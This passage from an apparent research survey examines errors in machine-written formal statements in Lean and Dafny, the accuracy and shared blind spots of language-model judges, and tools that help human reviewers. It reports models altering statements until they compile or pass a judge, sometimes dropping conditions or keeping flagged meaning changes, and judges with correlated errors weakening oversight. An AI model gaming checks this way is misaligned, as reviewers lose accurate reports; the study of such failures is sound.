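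Feedback rarely spoiled a good translation. Of the 45 that passed without tools, 37 also passed with feedback, as did 90 others. At least 59 of the 76 failures were on problems where the model without tools had produced nothing that compiled. So repair mostly turns failures that Lean would have caught into failures that a person has to catch. LeanSide's silent corrections of students' steps came from the same kind of repair loop.

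Long runs were much less reliable than short ones. With feedback on, 83% of runs that took one or two steps produced a statement that passed, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24. Part of that drop is harmless, because 111 of the 908 runs never compiled. But even if all 111 were among the longest runs, only 18 of the remaining 46 (39%) would have passed. Difficulty may explain more of the drop than length itself, since hard statements take longer and are easier to get wrong.

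People also edit Lean code until it compiles, but a person who drops a condition probably remembers doing so and can tell the reviewer.

### Which statements get proved

A project that keeps only the statements a prover can prove changes the mix of errors again. Suppose a model writes 800 statements, of which 600 are faithful, 100 are false and 100 are too easy, meaning too weak or vacuous. Provers succeed on 90% of the easy ones. The result depends heavily on how many of the faithful ones they can prove:

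| | Written | Proved, if provers manage 40% of faithful ones | Proved, if they manage 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 600 | 240 | 30 |
| Too easy | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| False | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share of proved statements that are wrong** | | **90 of 330 (27%)** | **90 of 120 (75%)** |

Before proving, 25% of the statements were wrong. Requiring a proof rules out the false ones but also selects for easy ones. With these numbers, the benefit outweighs the selection effect only if provers succeed on more than 45% of the faithful statements. They may well do so on textbook exercises, but they usually don't on open problems. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the company's AlphaProof Nexus system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (9%).

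Research projects often accept a disproof as readily as a proof, which puts the false statements back among the results. If the system in the 5% case also disproved 90 of the 100 false statements, 180 of its 210 results would be about the wrong claim. This fits the experience of *Formal Conjectures*, whose maintainers mostly find misformalizations when they inspect automatic proofs and disproofs.

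The assumed split between false and easy statements is probably too pessimistic, though. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful ones, of which only 3 were too weak, 4 were unprovable and 7 were at least as hard as intended. If provers still succeeded on 90% of the weak statements, this mix would make about 14% of proved statements unfaithful at a 40% success rate on the other provable statements, and about 41% at a 5% success rate.

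The Lean statements of integer-sequence conjectures are better still. Adamczewski (2026) reports in *OEIS Open* that a Gemini-based agent wrote them, and that a person reviewed all 44 that AlphaProof Nexus resolved and found no misformalization. If one in eight of the 492 statements had been too easy, as in the table, the system would have proved about 55 of those, more than the 44 it resolved in total. Claims about integer sequences need few definitions, so there is less to get wrong.

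Adamczewski then gave the same 492 statements to newer models without checking them further, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147. Adamczewski thinks some of the statements are probably misformalized and that those are easier to resolve. Adamczewski (2026) discussed the results in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, on a mailing list for sequence enthusiasts, and a reader replied that one claimed disproof was certainly wrong because the agent had confused two sequences. The disproof was valid Lean, but someone who knew the sequences could see the mistake at once.

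Running a prover can help an audit find faulty statements. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes how Poiroux's team found the 118 faulty ProofNet entries. After each manual pass, they ran a prover and read its proofs to look for flaws in the statements that the manual pass had missed. They did this three times.

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the highest measured share of wrong statements among proved ones, in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They had a small model translate school competition problems and proposed answers into Lean, then tried to prove the results. An automatic check classed 74% of the 314 proved statements as true and non-trivial, but a manual audit put the faithful share at only about 43%. For a problem whose answer is 129, one proved statement was that some n exists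 with n > 125 and n = 129, which is true but leaves out the whole problem.

That 43% is a rough estimate because one person read 45 examples, and it depends heavily on two categories with six examples each, one entirely faithful and the other entirely unfaithful. The translation model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. Bourigault and colleagues also don't report what share of the unproved statements were faithful, so their figure can't be used to separate the effect of selection from that of bad translation.

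Selection also affects how difficult the remaining errors are to spot. Once proofs have removed the false statements, the reviewer is left with specifications that permit too much or describe something other than what was intended. Siu and colleagues' participants did badly at noticing the first kind of error, when a specification allowed a robot to lose.

### More to read, and the same number of readers

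Models can produce formal code much faster than anyone can read it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the company Math, Inc. generated about 200,000 lines of Lean code for the sphere packing proofs in dimensions 8 and 24. The agent system *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers, producing 3,988 to 14,592 lines per run, at a cost of roughly $189 to $624.

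Reviewers can skip the proofs, which make up most of those lines. The statements and definitions can still be a lot to read, as with Cârstea's 1,400 lines, and some recent theorems depend on very long chains of definitions.

Nobody seems to have published how long a careful check of a formal statement takes. One person would need about 210 hours to read the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures* at the speed of Kaufman and Murali's programmers, around 100 seconds per item, and about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year, at 15 minutes each. Resolving a conjecture in Adamczewski's experiment cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model, which would not buy much of an expert's time.

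In ordinary software development, the share of code that humans review can fall when output grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

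Each reviewer left written comments on about as many pull requests as before. Of every 100 pull requests before, 39 got a written comment. Of the 310 that replaced them, about 65 did, but there were also 50% more reviewers. The number of pull requests without a written comment rose from 61 to 245. It seems that each reviewer could carefully review only a fixed amount of code, and that most of the extra code got no careful review.

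He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to receive human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the public code of AI developers. About 80% of changes without signs of AI got a human review. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person together with an AI closed with no explicit review.

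The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes. This is less reassuring for specifications than for code, because faulty code tends to crash or annoy a customer, which leads someone to reverse it, while a program still verifies without any visible failure when its specification is too weak.

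Most developers already hand part of the review to AI, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that this removes the difficulty of reviewing large volumes of code.

### Fewer errors, and whether people still notice them

There is a good case that machine authorship doesn't make the errors or the workload worse overall. Experts also misformalize. Browning and colleagues found misformalizations in 11 of their own 50 carefully reviewed statements. The newest models also depend much less on repair. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced more statements that compiled than the GPT-5.2 agent did with all its tools.

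They also seem to make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but a closer review by two newer models classed only 4 of those as real errors. The same review had missed about one error in six on older cases. Nobody has checked the roughly 190 translations per model that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the true error rates are unknown. Both translating models may also have seen these public textbooks in training. Research-level statements, which need more unusual definitions, could still need a lot of repair.

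The clearest of the four errors occurred when Opus 5.5 was translating a formula for the number of commutative groups with n elements. Its code ranges over the possible group structures on a fixed set of n elements and counts two as the same if they are isomorphic. But Lean filled in the set's built-in multiplication on both sides of the comparison, so every structure matched every other and the count was always 1. For n = 4, the right answer is 2. The error is hard to see because the multiplication Lean chose doesn't appear in the text of the statement.

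If errors become rare as well as subtle, reviewers might stop finding them. Experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They may give up sooner or need more evidence before reporting a target. Both could also happen when people audit formal statements. But reading a statement is slow reasoning about a single item, unlike scanning a picture, and no study appears to have varied the share of wrong formal statements to test for the same effect.

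The little available evidence doesn't suggest that detection collapses when errors are rare. The LeanSide students saw few unfaithful steps and still flagged most of them, while the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study had far more errors to find and did worse. The students had other advantages, so this comparison can't rule out a vigilance effect, but it does show that people can do well when errors are rare.

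As errors become rarer, a larger share of reviewers' objections will be false alarms, even if the reviewers stay equally alert. Zhang and colleagues consider a reviewer who misses 10% of wrong statements and objects to 10% of faithful ones. They calculate that 79% of this reviewer's objections are justified if 30% of statements are wrong, but only 8% if 1% are. A reviewer whose objections are nearly always mistaken may stop raising them, and colleagues may stop listening. That would lower the detection rate even if the reviewer were as attentive as before.

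Rarer errors still leave users of the statements much better off. If 300 of 1,000 statements are wrong and reviewers catch 49% of them, 153 wrong ones get through. If only 10 are wrong and reviewers catch none, 10 get through. The model would then have to write about 15 times as many statements for as many wrong ones to get through as before.

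## How accurate are language-model judges, and do they share blind spots?

Many projects hand part of the human audit to a language-model judge, which checks whether a formal statement means the same thing as its English source. In recent studies, judges mostly detect 75% to 95% of wrong statements and reject 10% to 30% of faithful ones. That detection rate looks much better than that of the programmers who caught 49% of wrong postconditions, though the judges checked different statements. Adding a second judge helps less than these rates suggest, because models tend to miss the same errors.

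### How the judges work

An early approach was to train a model to score translations. In *FormalAlign*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on matching pairs of English and Lean. Its score is the average of the probability the model assigns to the Lean text given the English and the similarity between its internal representations of the two. In one puzzle, 7 ligs equal 4 lags and 9 lags equal 20 lugs, and the task is to prove that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. A faulty Lean version left out the ligs, concluding `80 * c = 63` instead of `63 * a = 80 * c`. The similarity was 0.94, but the probability score was only 0.25, so the average of 0.59 fell below the pass mark of 0.7.

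For each good statement, Lu and colleagues made 21 damaged ones, for example by changing a constant or an exponent. Their published figures imply that, on a test set similar to its training data, the trained scorer accepted about 0.3% of the damaged statements and rejected 14% of the good ones. On competition problems from miniF2F, which differed more from its training data, it rejected nearly 40% of the good ones, while GPT-4 rejected 10% or fewer. Later researchers mostly prompt general-purpose models instead of training a scorer.

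The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to give it the English and the formal statement in a single prompt and ask whether they agree. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for a grade from 0 to 10. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* asks the judge whether the Lean statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the Lean statement. If both are true, the translation is faithful. If the Lean statement implies the textbook's but not the reverse, it is stronger than the source, which the audit allows. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook's, it fails.

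Amster and colleagues argue against giving a model the requirement and the contract in a single call, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased toward interpreting the contract as sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, avoids this with back-translation. One model receives only the formal statement and describes it in English. A second model compares that description with the original requirement, without access to the formal statement. For the faulty `RemoveFront` contract, the first model wrote that the result contained all elements except the last. The second model then only had to detect that this differs from removing the front element. The method depends on the first model, because the second can't recover any detail that the description leaves out.

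A judge can also grade a statement item by item. LeanScorer, from *Mathesis* (2025), splits the source into its conditions and its conclusion, grades how well the Lean code matches each, and combines the grades into one score. This should make a missing clause harder to overlook. It may help less with an error like the one in the `common` postcondition, which lay in how the parts fitted together. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) uses separate judgments for different aspects of a translation, namely whether it preserves the logic, whether its mathematics is consistent, and how well its code is written.

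Finally, a project can use judges from two companies and accept a statement only if both judges approve it, in the hope that models with different training will make different mistakes.

### Planted errors and harmless edits

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs, each made up of an English requirement and a formal statement. The formal statements are 362 Dafny contracts based on CloverBench and 2,872 theorem statements based on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition (1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq, another proof assistant). The wrong theorem statements came from rules that, for example, negated a statement, changed a number, or replaced "for all" with "there exists".

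If every edited statement in a benchmark like this were wrong, a judge could score well by noticing that a statement looks edited, without understanding it. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 edits that preserve the meaning, such as replacing a claim P with "not not P" or "true and P". For Dafny and Lean, the tool had to prove that each edited version was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, a general argument showed that each editing rule preserves meaning.

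They score judges by macro recall, the average of the share of wrong statements rejected and the share of faithful statements accepted. A judge that accepted everything would score 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the final judgments:

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
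| Back-translation, final judge also sees the code | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The back-translation prompts also include the hints, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, over which back-translation adds 4.2 to 6.0 points.

Macro recall hides a trade-off, which is clearest in Lean:

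| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, single call with hints | 96% | 30% |
| Lean, back-translation | 88% | 13% |
| Dafny, single call with hints | 92% | 14% |
| Dafny, back-translation | 95% | 8% |

On Dafny, back-translation reduced both missed errors and false alarms. On Lean, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, and the share of wrong statements that the judge missed rose from about 4% to 12%. If 10% of a project's Lean statements were wrong, about 0.6% of the statements accepted by a single call with hints would be wrong, compared with about 1.5% after back-translation. But only 27% of the single call's objections would be justified, compared with 44% for back-translation. The single call is better if missed errors are the main worry, and back-translation is better if experts have to follow up every objection.

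Further experiments support the idea that seeing the source biases a model's reading. When the first model could see the requirement while describing the code, the detection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. Letting the final judge see the code as well as the description lowered macro recall by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mostly through extra false alarms. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the hints changed macro recall by less than a point, so the judge wasn't relying on the list for its answers.

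The choice of model mattered more than the design. With a single call on Lean and no hints, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94.6, GPT-5.6 Luna 63.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off 54.7. Back-translation raised the two weaker judges to about 82, even when the final judge also saw the code. It raised Gemini only to 95.2, slightly below the 95.6 Gemini scored with a single call and hints. Back-translation therefore seems to help mostly weaker judges.

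An earlier paper, *Mathesis*, found the opposite, as Amster and colleagues note. It used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the two designs on model-written Lean statements. Back-translation had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.65, while the judge that saw both texts scored 0.85. The older model may have lost details when it described the code, or back-translation may be worse at catching errors that models actually make.

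Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. In the claimcheck benchmark, 92% of the wrong Isabelle statements are plain negations, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. None of the editing rules used to plant errors would produce a mistake like using `HasSum` for ordinary convergence.

### Errors that models made themselves

*ProofPatch* reports results for a single-call judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on 1,487 labelled statements, mostly model-written translations of the ProofNet exercises. The judge classified 84.5% of them correctly. It detected 87% of the wrong statements, and the published figures imply that it rejected about 20% of the faithful ones.

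It did much worse on the 143 graduate-level statements in the set, where only 40 of its 78 objections were right. The labels came from human audits by Zhang and colleagues. *ProofPatch* had left out statements with middling grades, which should have made the task easier.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. On the 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule matched the human majority on 54 (91.5%), only one more than if they had accepted everything that compiled. Six translations didn't compile, so rejecting them didn't require a judge. The majority rejected six of the other 53. The judges caught four of those six but also rejected three translations that the majority had accepted.

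LeanScorer matched the majority on only 45 of the 59 translations, mainly because it rejected 11 of the 47 that people considered faithful. It ran on DeepSeek-V3, an older model, so this result doesn't show that item-by-item grading is a bad design.

The audits of GPT-5.2's own agent give a better estimate. The human majority confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections, and the audited sample of accepted translations suggests that about 6 of the other 131 were wrong. By these estimates, the judges rejected about 91% of the wrong translations and about 9% of the correct ones. Because the sample was small, the 91% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%, even if the human labels were perfect.

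Testing gives firmer evidence of error than human labels do. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge Verus specifications it had written. The model approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. Even if it had also approved all 336 that passed every test, 13% of the specifications it accepted would have been wrong, compared with 36% before judging. A different judge might have done better, since a model that misread a problem while writing could easily misread it again while judging.

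In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, two authors with Lean expertise regraded 20 verdicts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. One of the two disputed rejections involved a definition. The textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition, `PowerBounded M a`, takes the constant `M` as an argument, and one can then state in a theorem that such an `M` exists. This is a standard way to write Lean, but the judge treated `M` as an extra hypothesis. Ten acceptances are too few to measure how many errors the judge missed. Even if 15% of its acceptances were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no errors about a fifth of the time.

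### Two judges with the same blind spot

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of wrong statements, and a project rejects anything that either judge objects to. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Now suppose that the second judge misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed. Among 100 wrong statements, the results are:

| | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
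| First judge misses | 20 | 20 |
| Second judge misses | 20 | 20 |
| Both miss | 4 | 12 |

Each judge is as accurate as before, but three times as many errors get through because the judges' mistakes are correlated. The second judge still reduces the misses from 20 to 12, but it also adds its own false alarms.

There is good evidence that models' errors are correlated in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Using models from different companies isn't a reliable safeguard. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

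In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found that the overlap grows as models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If that also holds for formal statements, a judge will overrate most the models whose translation errors it is least able to detect.

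When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote may not correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

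These results don't carry over directly to judges of formal statements. When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, their agreement is informative because they could have chosen different wrong answers, whereas two judges that both accept a wrong statement have necessarily given the same answer. The useful figure for judges is how many of the wrong statements accepted by one judge are also accepted by the other, and measuring it requires a set of statements that someone has shown to be wrong.

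Across all the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, or 98.7%. Most of those translations were probably faithful, and two good judges should both accept them. Gemini was also more lenient, accepting 1,558 translations in total. The high overlap therefore doesn't prove that the judges share errors.

*FormalScience* (2026), which translates scientific problems into Lean, found a similar pattern with two judges whose verdicts were only weakly correlated (0.28 to 0.37). The lenient judge accepted 91% to 100% of the GPT-5.1 translations that the strict judge accepted, but leniency alone can produce such a high overlap.

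The human audits of GPT-5.2's agent allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.2 and Gemini miss the same errors. Gemini objected to three of the 134 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the human majority judged one of the three a real error and the other two faithful. About 6 of the 131 translations that both judges accepted were probably wrong, so GPT-5.2 missed about seven errors, of which Gemini caught one. Gemini missed between 16 and 27 of the 53 confirmed errors that GPT-5.2 caught, or roughly 30% to 50%, but about 85% of those that GPT-5.2 missed. The 85% figure rests on only about seven errors, so it is weak evidence that the judges' errors are correlated. Some correlation is expected anyway, because subtle errors are harder for every judge to catch.

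Two judges can also reject similar shares of items while disagreeing about which ones to reject. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for single-call judging and gpt-oss-120b, from a different family, for the final step of back-translation. The single-call judge rejected 42% of 95 items from a textbook and the other judge rejected 40%, but their verdicts matched on only 72.6% of the items. These figures imply that both judges rejected 26 items and only one judge rejected each of another 26. Without labels for all 95 items, there's no way to tell which of the disputed 26 are errors.

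Agreement between language-model judges isn't evidence that they are accurate. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a study of machine-written literature reviews, two judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality measured, including those where they matched experts poorly. The study suggests that both judges favoured polished writing over well-supported claims.

How a project resolves disagreements between judges also affects how many errors it catches. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, review 69 rejected translations that people had already labelled. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked each review. Counting a translation as wrong if either model objected would have caught 54 of the 57 errors and raised 7 false alarms on the 12 faithful translations. Instead, when the models disagreed about whether something was an error, they discussed it and GPT-6.1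 Sol had the final say. This discarded seven correct objections and three false alarms, leaving 47 errors caught and 4 false alarms. Across all their review runs, GPT-6.1 Sol kept its original verdict in 27 of 28 discussions.

### An older judge grading newer models

Judges also go out of date, as GPT-5.2 did when it graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed its 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. They attributed 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to faulty source statements, and 7 to a mix of GPT-5.2's mistakes and faulty source statements.

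Zhang and colleagues used Lean to confirm some of the judge's mistakes. For nine pairs of translations, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's version and rejected the other's, but Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these pairs the translations were identical, yet GPT-5.2 graded them 10 and 2. In another case it objected that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the required permutation, but a direct calculation in Lean showed that it was not. GPT-5.2's most common mistake was rejecting a correct translation because the Lean code expressed the idea in an unusual way.

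The simple remedies didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade each rejected translation five more times, and 37 of the 50 mistaken rejections stood. Requiring a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to reject the translation as well still caught all four translation errors but left 29 mistaken rejections. In a separate test on the older, human-labelled rejections, they gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions that each translation used. It accepted the same 8 of 16 faithful translations with and without the definitions.

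GPT-5.2 rejected an estimated 8% of the faithful translations by its own agent. For the two newer models, it rejected at least 11% of the translations that compiled and in which the review found no error. The newer models made far fewer mistakes, so nearly all of the rejections of their work were false alarms. A project that kept using this judge would conclude that its newest translators were much less reliable than they were.

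It is less clear how often an old judge accepts a new model's errors, because nobody has audited the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. When GPT-5.2 repeated the grading, its majority verdict was to accept two of the four errors it had originally rejected. In the review that found only four errors, Opus 5.5 was checking its own translations, so it could have missed errors for the same reason it made them.

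### When a rejection leads to a rewrite

If a person checks each of the judge's objections, a false alarm wastes time. In an automatic loop, it can do more damage, because the model rewrites a faithful statement until the judge accepts it.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* derives bounds on this effect. Consider a loop that generates translations until one passes every check. Suppose that on 100 problems it ends with 70 faithful translations, 20 wrong ones, and 10 problems where nothing passes. Now add a judge that rejects 10% of those faithful translations and misses half of the wrong ones. If the loop would generate the same series of translations either way, the number of wrong results afterwards is

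- at least 10, because the judge accepts half of the 20 wrong translations;
- at most 27, because a different wrong translation could later replace each of the 10 it catches, and also each of the 7 faithful ones it rejects.

A judge that catches half of all errors can still leave a project with more errors than before, but only if it sometimes rejects faithful translations. The paper also proves that a loop can't turn a correct first draft into a wrong result unless a check rejects the draft first.

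In its experiments, the judge that compared each formal statement with its source sentence filtered out more errors of meaning than the other judges. But the loop prioritized getting the prover to accept the code, and it sometimes kept a change of meaning that a judge had flagged. LeanSide's silent corrections arose in a similar way.

### Do judges and people miss the same statements?

A judge is most useful to a human reviewer if it catches errors the reviewer misses. Kaufman and Murali's programmers missed 51% of errors, and the judge in *ProofPatch* missed 13%. For a reviewer and a judge with those rates, about 7% of errors would get past both if their misses were independent. If the reviewer missed every error the judge missed, 13% would get past both, and the reviewer would catch no errors beyond the judge's and could add only false alarms.

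Measuring whether humans and language-model judges miss the same errors requires a third method of finding them. In a small example, *ProofPatch* used searches in Lean to expose 47 wrong statements. Human labelers had missed two of them, and the judge accepted seven, including the same two. If the misses were unrelated, the chance of both human misses being among the judge's seven would be only about 2%. But the two statements are versions of the same exercise with the same fault, so they are closer to one shared miss than two, and the chance of a single miss overlapping is about 15%.

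In the audits by Zhang and colleagues, both judges and two of the three human reviewers missed the error in the `HasSum` theorem. For the exercise about sets of matrices closed under products and inverses, Gemini and one reviewer each gave the faulty translation 10, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6. But the judges' joint rule also rejected two translations that the human majority accepted, and checks in Lean later confirmed that the rule was right. Counting these cases can't show how much the blind spots overlap, because the researchers' choice of statements to recheck affected which cases they found.

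The AI audits of AnnalsChallenge found mistakes that expert reviewers had missed, so models and experts are far from sharing all their blind spots. But the prompt encouraged those models to test the statements, whereas a typical judge only reads two texts and gives a verdict. There is no record of how many errors the audits missed.

Judges and people seem to raise different false alarms. Judges often object to unfamiliar but correct Lean conventions, such as the extra argument in `PowerBounded`, which an experienced reviewer recognises at once. A person who knows Lean well can therefore dismiss many of a judge's objections quickly.

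No large study appears to have given people and judges the same wrong statements and reported how many each missed alone and how many both missed. Most of the evidence is about Lean. For Dafny and Verus, there are judge results and human studies of similar tasks, but not on the same specifications. The 52 postconditions from Kaufman and Murali's experiment would be an easy place to start, because their human error rates have already been measured. Judges would have to read each postcondition without running it, because running it would make many of the errors easy to find.

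## Which aids help a human reviewer find the error?

A language-model judge gives a verdict on a whole statement. Other aids give the reviewer something smaller to check, such as one input with the output a specification allows, or a case where a theorem fails. An aid can flag wrong statements well and still help the reviewer little, because the reviewer may misread a flag, ignore it, or check less carefully when there isn't one. Most studies count only the flags, and few compare the errors people find with and without the aid.

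### Examples and tests

In Kaufman, Murali and colleagues' experiment, only one in ten of the programmers who saw the wrong postcondition for `common` rejected it. Few people would accept it after seeing that it rules out the right answer for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], but reviewers have to find such a case first.

TiCoder, a research tool for generating code, uses a language model to write several programs and several tests from one English request. It runs every test on every program and first shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly. A test that two of five programs pass and three fail scores 2/3 for evenness, and a test that all five pass scores 0. The user says whether the test's expected output is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that are inconsistent with that answer. The same method could work for specifications if a model wrote several from one English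 sentence, but no test would separate them if they all shared a mistake.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested the assistant TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them academics. In each of three tasks, participants had to pick the correct program from a set that started with one correct program and four buggy ones. They used a different version of the assistant for each task.

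| Before choosing a program, participants | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| saw no tests | 40% | 328 seconds |
| judged two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds |
| supplied the outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. The percentages appear to come from 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17 tasks, so all three are rough estimates.

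The tests also narrowed the participants' choices, because a correct answer eliminated one or two of the four buggy programs. Suppose people without tests spread their mistakes evenly over those four. Eliminating two would then rule out half of the mistakes, and if everyone affected chose correctly instead, accuracy would rise from 40% to 70% even if nobody had learned anything from the examples. A reviewer with a single specification has no alternatives to eliminate, and the participants were judging programs, not specifications.

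One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that output approved it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 3. As Fakhoury and colleagues point out, people might also have approved a test with 3 as the output, which would be wrong. An aid for specifications might therefore work better if reviewers gave their own answer before seeing what the specification allows.

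People seem to gain less when they have to come up with the examples themselves. Drawing example paths made no significant difference in Hurley and colleagues' experiment with robot specifications, and the programmers who thought aloud in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment mostly used counterexamples to confirm something they already suspected. An aid that supplies the counterexample could help people who don't yet suspect anything, though neither experiment tested that.

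There is much better evidence that tests flag wrong specifications by themselves. Lahiri reports that automated checks on expert-labelled Dafny specifications found three wrong labels and two miscopied specifications, all of which the labellers had missed. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), automatically generated tests exposed wrong preconditions and postconditions that a hand-made test set would have let through. Contest tests also exposed faults in more than a third of the Verus specifications from GPT-5.3-Codex that compiled.

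Ordinary test assertions mostly catch contracts that are too weak. To catch the opposite fault, Faria and colleagues added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. Suppose `k` is the result of searching for 3 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3]:

```
assert k == 0 || k == 3;   // should verify
assert k == 0;             // should not verify
```

If the second line verifies, the contract guarantees the first occurrence, which the English description didn't require. With tests like this, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts that had differed from the expert versions, but the researchers already knew which four those were. A failure to verify isn't conclusive, because Dafny can't prove some true assertions without a helper fact.

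### Proof attempts and test lemmas

When one of AlphaProof's regular runs on *Formal Conjectures* settles an open problem, the formal statement is usually wrong, and the proof or disproof helps the maintainers locate the error.

Part of Erdős problem 918 asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices that needs ℵ₂ colours if neighbours must get different colours, although any ℵ₁ of its vertices need at most ℵ₀. (These are the three smallest infinite sizes, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers.) An internal draft said "exactly ℵ₀" instead of "at most ℵ₀", and AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft's version, since no such graph can exist. If some ℵ₁ vertices have no edges between them, one colour is enough for those. Otherwise, each colour covers at most ℵ₀ vertices, so any ℵ₁ vertices need ℵ₁ colours. Comparing the draft with its source might not have revealed the mistake, because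 one of the two papers that pose the problem doesn't say "at most".

*Formal Conjectures* doesn't break down its 291 fixes by how people found them, so it is unclear how many errors these runs catch. In one benchmark, AlphaProof made ten attempts at each of 100 statements and disproved none, yet a later audit found four that nobody can prove as stated. Earlier runs may already have removed the statements that were easy to disprove. Even so, failing to disprove a statement in many attempts is weak evidence that it is right.

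*AuXSpec* allows a comparison between reading and attempting proofs. One author with Lean experience read all 300 test problems, and proof attempts on the same problems produced counterexamples. Only 3 of the 14 wrong specifications were found by both methods. At least 9 were found only by reading, so proof attempts added at most 2.

AnnalsChallenge provides some evidence that human reviewers benefit when language models first try special cases and look for easy proofs. After the models had done this, its expert team confirmed mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements reviewed. There was no comparison group, so a second human reading might also have found some of the 11.

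Test lemmas can reveal faults in a new definition. The faulty definition of polynomial growth in *Formal Conjectures* admitted only finite groups. A lemma stating that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the fault, and a reviewer can judge that lemma without working through the definition. If a definition admits too much, a lemma about something it should exclude can reveal the fault. *Formal Conjectures* doesn't report how many faulty definitions its test lemmas have caught, or whether they help reviewers find more errors.

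### Changing a statement to see what happens

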